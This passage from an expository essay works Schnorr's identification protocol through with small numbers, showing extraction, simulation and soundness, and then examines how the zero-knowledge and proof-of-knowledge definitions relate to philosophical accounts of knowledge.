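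Later papers dealt with smaller matters. A limit on the average number of steps lets an extractor occasionally run for a very long time, so Goldreich's *Strong Proofs of Knowledge* gives a version in which the extractor must finish within a fixed polynomial limit. Bellare and Goldreich's *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge* identifies a gap between definitions that cover provers that use randomness and those that cover only provers that don't, and closes it for all the natural cases.

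### Schnorr's protocol with small numbers

Claus Schnorr's identification protocol of 1989 is simple enough to check by hand. We replace every number except the exponents by its remainder on division by 23. The powers of 2 then repeat after eleven steps:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

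The prover's secret is the exponent 7, and everyone knows the corresponding power, 13. With numbers this small, anybody can read the secret off the table, but a table for the sizes that people use in practice might have 2^256 columns. One round goes like this:

1. The prover picks a random exponent r from 0 to 10 and sends the opening message t = 2^r. If r = 4, he sends 16.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c from 0 to 10, say 3.
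3. The prover answers with s, the remainder of r + 7c on division by 11. Here 4 + 21 = 25, so s = 3.
4. The verifier checks that 2^s equals t × 13^c. Here 2^3 = 8. On the other side, 13^3 leaves 12, and 16 × 12 = 192 leaves 8.

The check works because 13 is 2^7, so t × 13^c is 2^(r + 7c). The answer alone doesn't reveal the secret, because r is random and makes every value of s equally likely.

To extract the secret, we run the prover until he has sent 16 and record his answer to the challenge 3. We then return him to the point just after he sent 16 and send the challenge 5 instead. Now 4 + 35 = 39, which leaves 6 on division by 11, so he answers 6. Both answers contain the same r, which cancels when we subtract the first answer from the second, leaving 6 − 3 = 3. The challenges differ by 5 − 3 = 2, so twice the secret must leave 3 on division by 11. The only exponent from 0 to 10 that fits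 is 7, since 2 × 7 = 14 leaves 3.

The verifier can't do this, because she can't send the prover back in time and gets only one answer to each opening message. The same prover can therefore reveal the secret to an extractor and nothing to a verifier. He must never use the same r twice, because that would let the verifier get a second answer to the same opening message. In 2010 hackers worked out Sony's signing key for the PlayStation 3 because the company's software, which used a closely related scheme, had used the same random number in every signature.

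To simulate a round without the secret, we choose the challenge and the answer first. Take c = 6 and s = 8. The opening message has to satisfy 2^8 = t × 13^6, which is 3 = t × 6, so t = 12, because 12 × 6 = 72 leaves 3. The table below compares this transcript with the other two:

| How we got it | Opening message | Challenge | Answer | Both sides of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real round | 16 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
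| Same prover, taken back | 16 | 5 | 6 | 18 |
| Simulated without the secret | 12 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

Each of the 121 possible pairs of challenge and answer fixes one opening message. If the verifier picks her challenges at random, a real round produces each of the 121 transcripts with equal probability. The simulator does the same if it picks its pairs at random.

A recording of the round is no evidence to anyone else, since the verifier could have made it by herself. In Easwaran's terms, the proof isn't transferable. The verifier's confidence depends on having chosen the challenge after she saw the opening message, and a third party would have to take her word for that.

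A dishonest verifier might calculate her challenge from the opening message instead of choosing it at random. With eleven possible challenges, the simulator can guess the challenge, start again if the guess is wrong, and expect to succeed after about eleven attempts. With 2^128 possible challenges, this would take far too long, so we can prove only what *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Notes* calls honest-verifier zero knowledge. Using short challenges over many rounds avoids this problem but takes longer.

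A bluffing prover can also use the simulator's method. He guesses that the challenge will be 6, sends 12 and prepares to answer 8. He succeeds one time in eleven, so the knowledge error is 1/11. Anyone who succeeds more often must be able to answer at least two challenges for some opening message, and those two answers are enough to compute the secret. Bellare and Goldreich proved that repeating a protocol in sequence multiplies the knowledge errors together, apart from a small factor. A bluffer's chance of passing ten rounds is about one in 26 billion.

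### Translating the definitions into the logic of knowledge

In Hintikka's model, the verifier knows from the start that the exponent is 7, because 23, 2 and 13 determine it. The model therefore can't describe what the protocol keeps secret from her.

In *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988) introduced a notion of practical knowledge that takes computation into account. Roughly, someone practically knows a fact if she can run an efficient test on what she has seen and so establish, with little chance of error, that the fact is true. A successful interactive proof gives the verifier practical knowledge of the statement. They proved that if the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier doesn't gain practical knowledge of any other fact or learn how to compute anything new, such as the factors of a number.

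This result goes in one direction only, which left open whether a protocol could be safe by the standards of the logic and still leak something that the logic cannot express. *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge* (Halpern, Pass and Raman, 2009) closed that gap with a formula that is true exactly when a proof is zero-knowledge. The formula means roughly that if the verifier can efficiently produce something that meets a given condition, such as being a prime factor of N, after the conversation, she could also have done so before it.

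The logic also helps to identify what the verifier in Schnorr's protocol does learn, which is that the prover has the exponent. Unlike a mathematical truth, this is true in some possible worlds and false in others, just as "there is a dog in the yard" is, so even Hintikka's model allows her to learn it. Feige and colleagues call this "knowledge about knowledge". The 1988 paper shows that if the prover is also limited to polynomial time, any nontrivial interactive proof must be about his knowledge in this way. A prover with no more computing power than the verifier must start with something she lacks in order to tell her anything she couldn't have worked out herself.

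### From gains to a stock of knowledge

Neither definition covers everything a person knows, since zero knowledge is about what a conversation adds and extraction is about whether a machine has a particular secret. One might hope to extend the first definition to everything a person knows by counting a fact as already known if hearing it would add nothing. This seems right for the number 83,190, since nobody learns much from hearing that it is composite.

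But the suggestion fails for chess. If someone announced the result of perfect play, a program that prints the same one-word answer would be a perfect simulator, so the announcement would convey no knowledge, and Ann would have known the result all along. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem only because they don't count the truth of the statement x as a leak. The definition of possession has a similar weakness, since an extractor could print the right word without using the prover.

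A cryptographer would reply that we should ask whether someone has evidence we could check, such as a complete strategy, rather than whether she has the word "draw". This restriction is reasonable for secrets and certificates, but a philosopher should object to it, because most mathematical knowledge is knowledge that something is true, and people usually have it without having the whole proof.

### Counting everything in polynomial time as already known

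The simulator may take any polynomial number of steps, so a result that someone could compute in polynomial time, such as whether an untested Mersenne number is prime, counts as adding nothing to her knowledge. Philosophers should object most to this feature, because it wrongly implies that ordinary discoveries of this kind teach us nothing.

Goldwasser and colleagues remark in a footnote that their definitions would work with any time limit, and that they chose polynomial time for simplicity and because they thought it was the most important case. If the limit is one minute, the announcement of a new record prime conveys a lot of knowledge.

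A generous time limit is cautious when it applies to the dishonest verifier, because the protocol then has to withstand a more powerful opponent, but not when it applies to the simulator. If the verifier took n steps in the conversation and the simulator takes n^6, the conversation may have saved her centuries of computing, yet under the definition she gained nothing. Micali and Pass proposed a stricter version in 2006, in which the simulator may take only slightly longer than the verifier took in the conversation it imitates. This is close to setting the limit by the agent's own computing time.

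### Fixed sizes and unproved assumptions

Polynomial limits describe how running time grows, here with the number of digits in the public values, so they don't constrain it at a fixed size, just as they don't for chess on an ordinary board. For all public values up to a given length, an extractor could contain a table of every secret and never run the prover. The existence of an extractor alone therefore implies nothing about a particular prover.

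A cryptographer can respond by writing down the extractor, as Rogaway did with his programs for finding collisions. Schnorr's extractor takes two answers to the same opening message, does two subtractions and divides one result by the other. This works for 13 and 23, and also for a single public value with hundreds of digits. Anyone who can give the two answers can compute the secret in a few steps of arithmetic, and we can say this without mentioning growth rates. A philosopher who wants verdicts about individual cases therefore has less to object to here than with most results in complexity theory.

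Zero-knowledge proofs don't always need unproved assumptions. Neither the extraction nor the simulation in Schnorr's protocol assumes that exponents are hard to find. The 1985 proof about squares doesn't need an assumption either, and Cramer, Damgård and MacKenzie, in *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Knowledge Without Intractability Assumptions*, give very efficient protocols for a wider class of secrets, also without unproved assumptions. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, show that if secure encryption exists, every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. One such statement is "this theorem has a formal proof of at most a million lines", so someone with such a proof could convince others that the theorem is true without showing them any of it.

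We can show without any assumption that a prover has the secret, but we need the assumptions to claim that others don't. If somebody published a fast method for finding exponents, Schnorr's protocol would still be a proof of knowledge, but everyone could pass it. We think nobody else has the secret partly because, as with factoring, no one has published a fast method.

### Having a secret without believing anything

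A smart card that runs Schnorr's protocol counts as knowing the secret under these definitions, although it presumably has no beliefs and doesn't understand arithmetic. Feige and colleagues point out that under the broadest definition a machine "may not even be 'aware' of its knowledge". The secret might be in a part of its code that it never uses, or it might be obtainable only through a complicated calculation on the results of many runs.

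The prover also doesn't need any justification. Suppose she picks 7 at random as the exponent, never checks it, and uses it to answer every challenge correctly. The knowledge error doesn't exclude her, because it allows for lucky guesses about the challenge, not about the secret. The extractor recovers 7, so she counts as knowing the exponent, though most epistemologists would say she only guessed it. The difference doesn't matter to a cryptographer, since a thief who guesses a key can open the account as easily as one who stole it. It matters little to a philosopher either, because she could check her guess by computing 2^7, and then she would know. Luck would be a serious objection if nobody could check the secret quickly, but cryptographers seldom define proofs of knowledge for such secrets.

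The lack of belief matters more when we use knowledge to explain what people do. A weather report in an unopened letter doesn't make anyone take an umbrella. The extractor's level of access makes a difference here. If it has complete control of a person and everything she owns, it can read the phone number in a notebook she has forgotten, and the number counts as known. Bellare and Goldreich let the extractor use only the prover's answers, so the number in the notebook counts only if she would consult the notebook when asked. This still doesn't require belief, but it requires the information to affect what she does, which is much of what Stalnaker wanted from knowledge. It also accounts for whether she would think to look in the notebook, which a count of computing steps leaves out.
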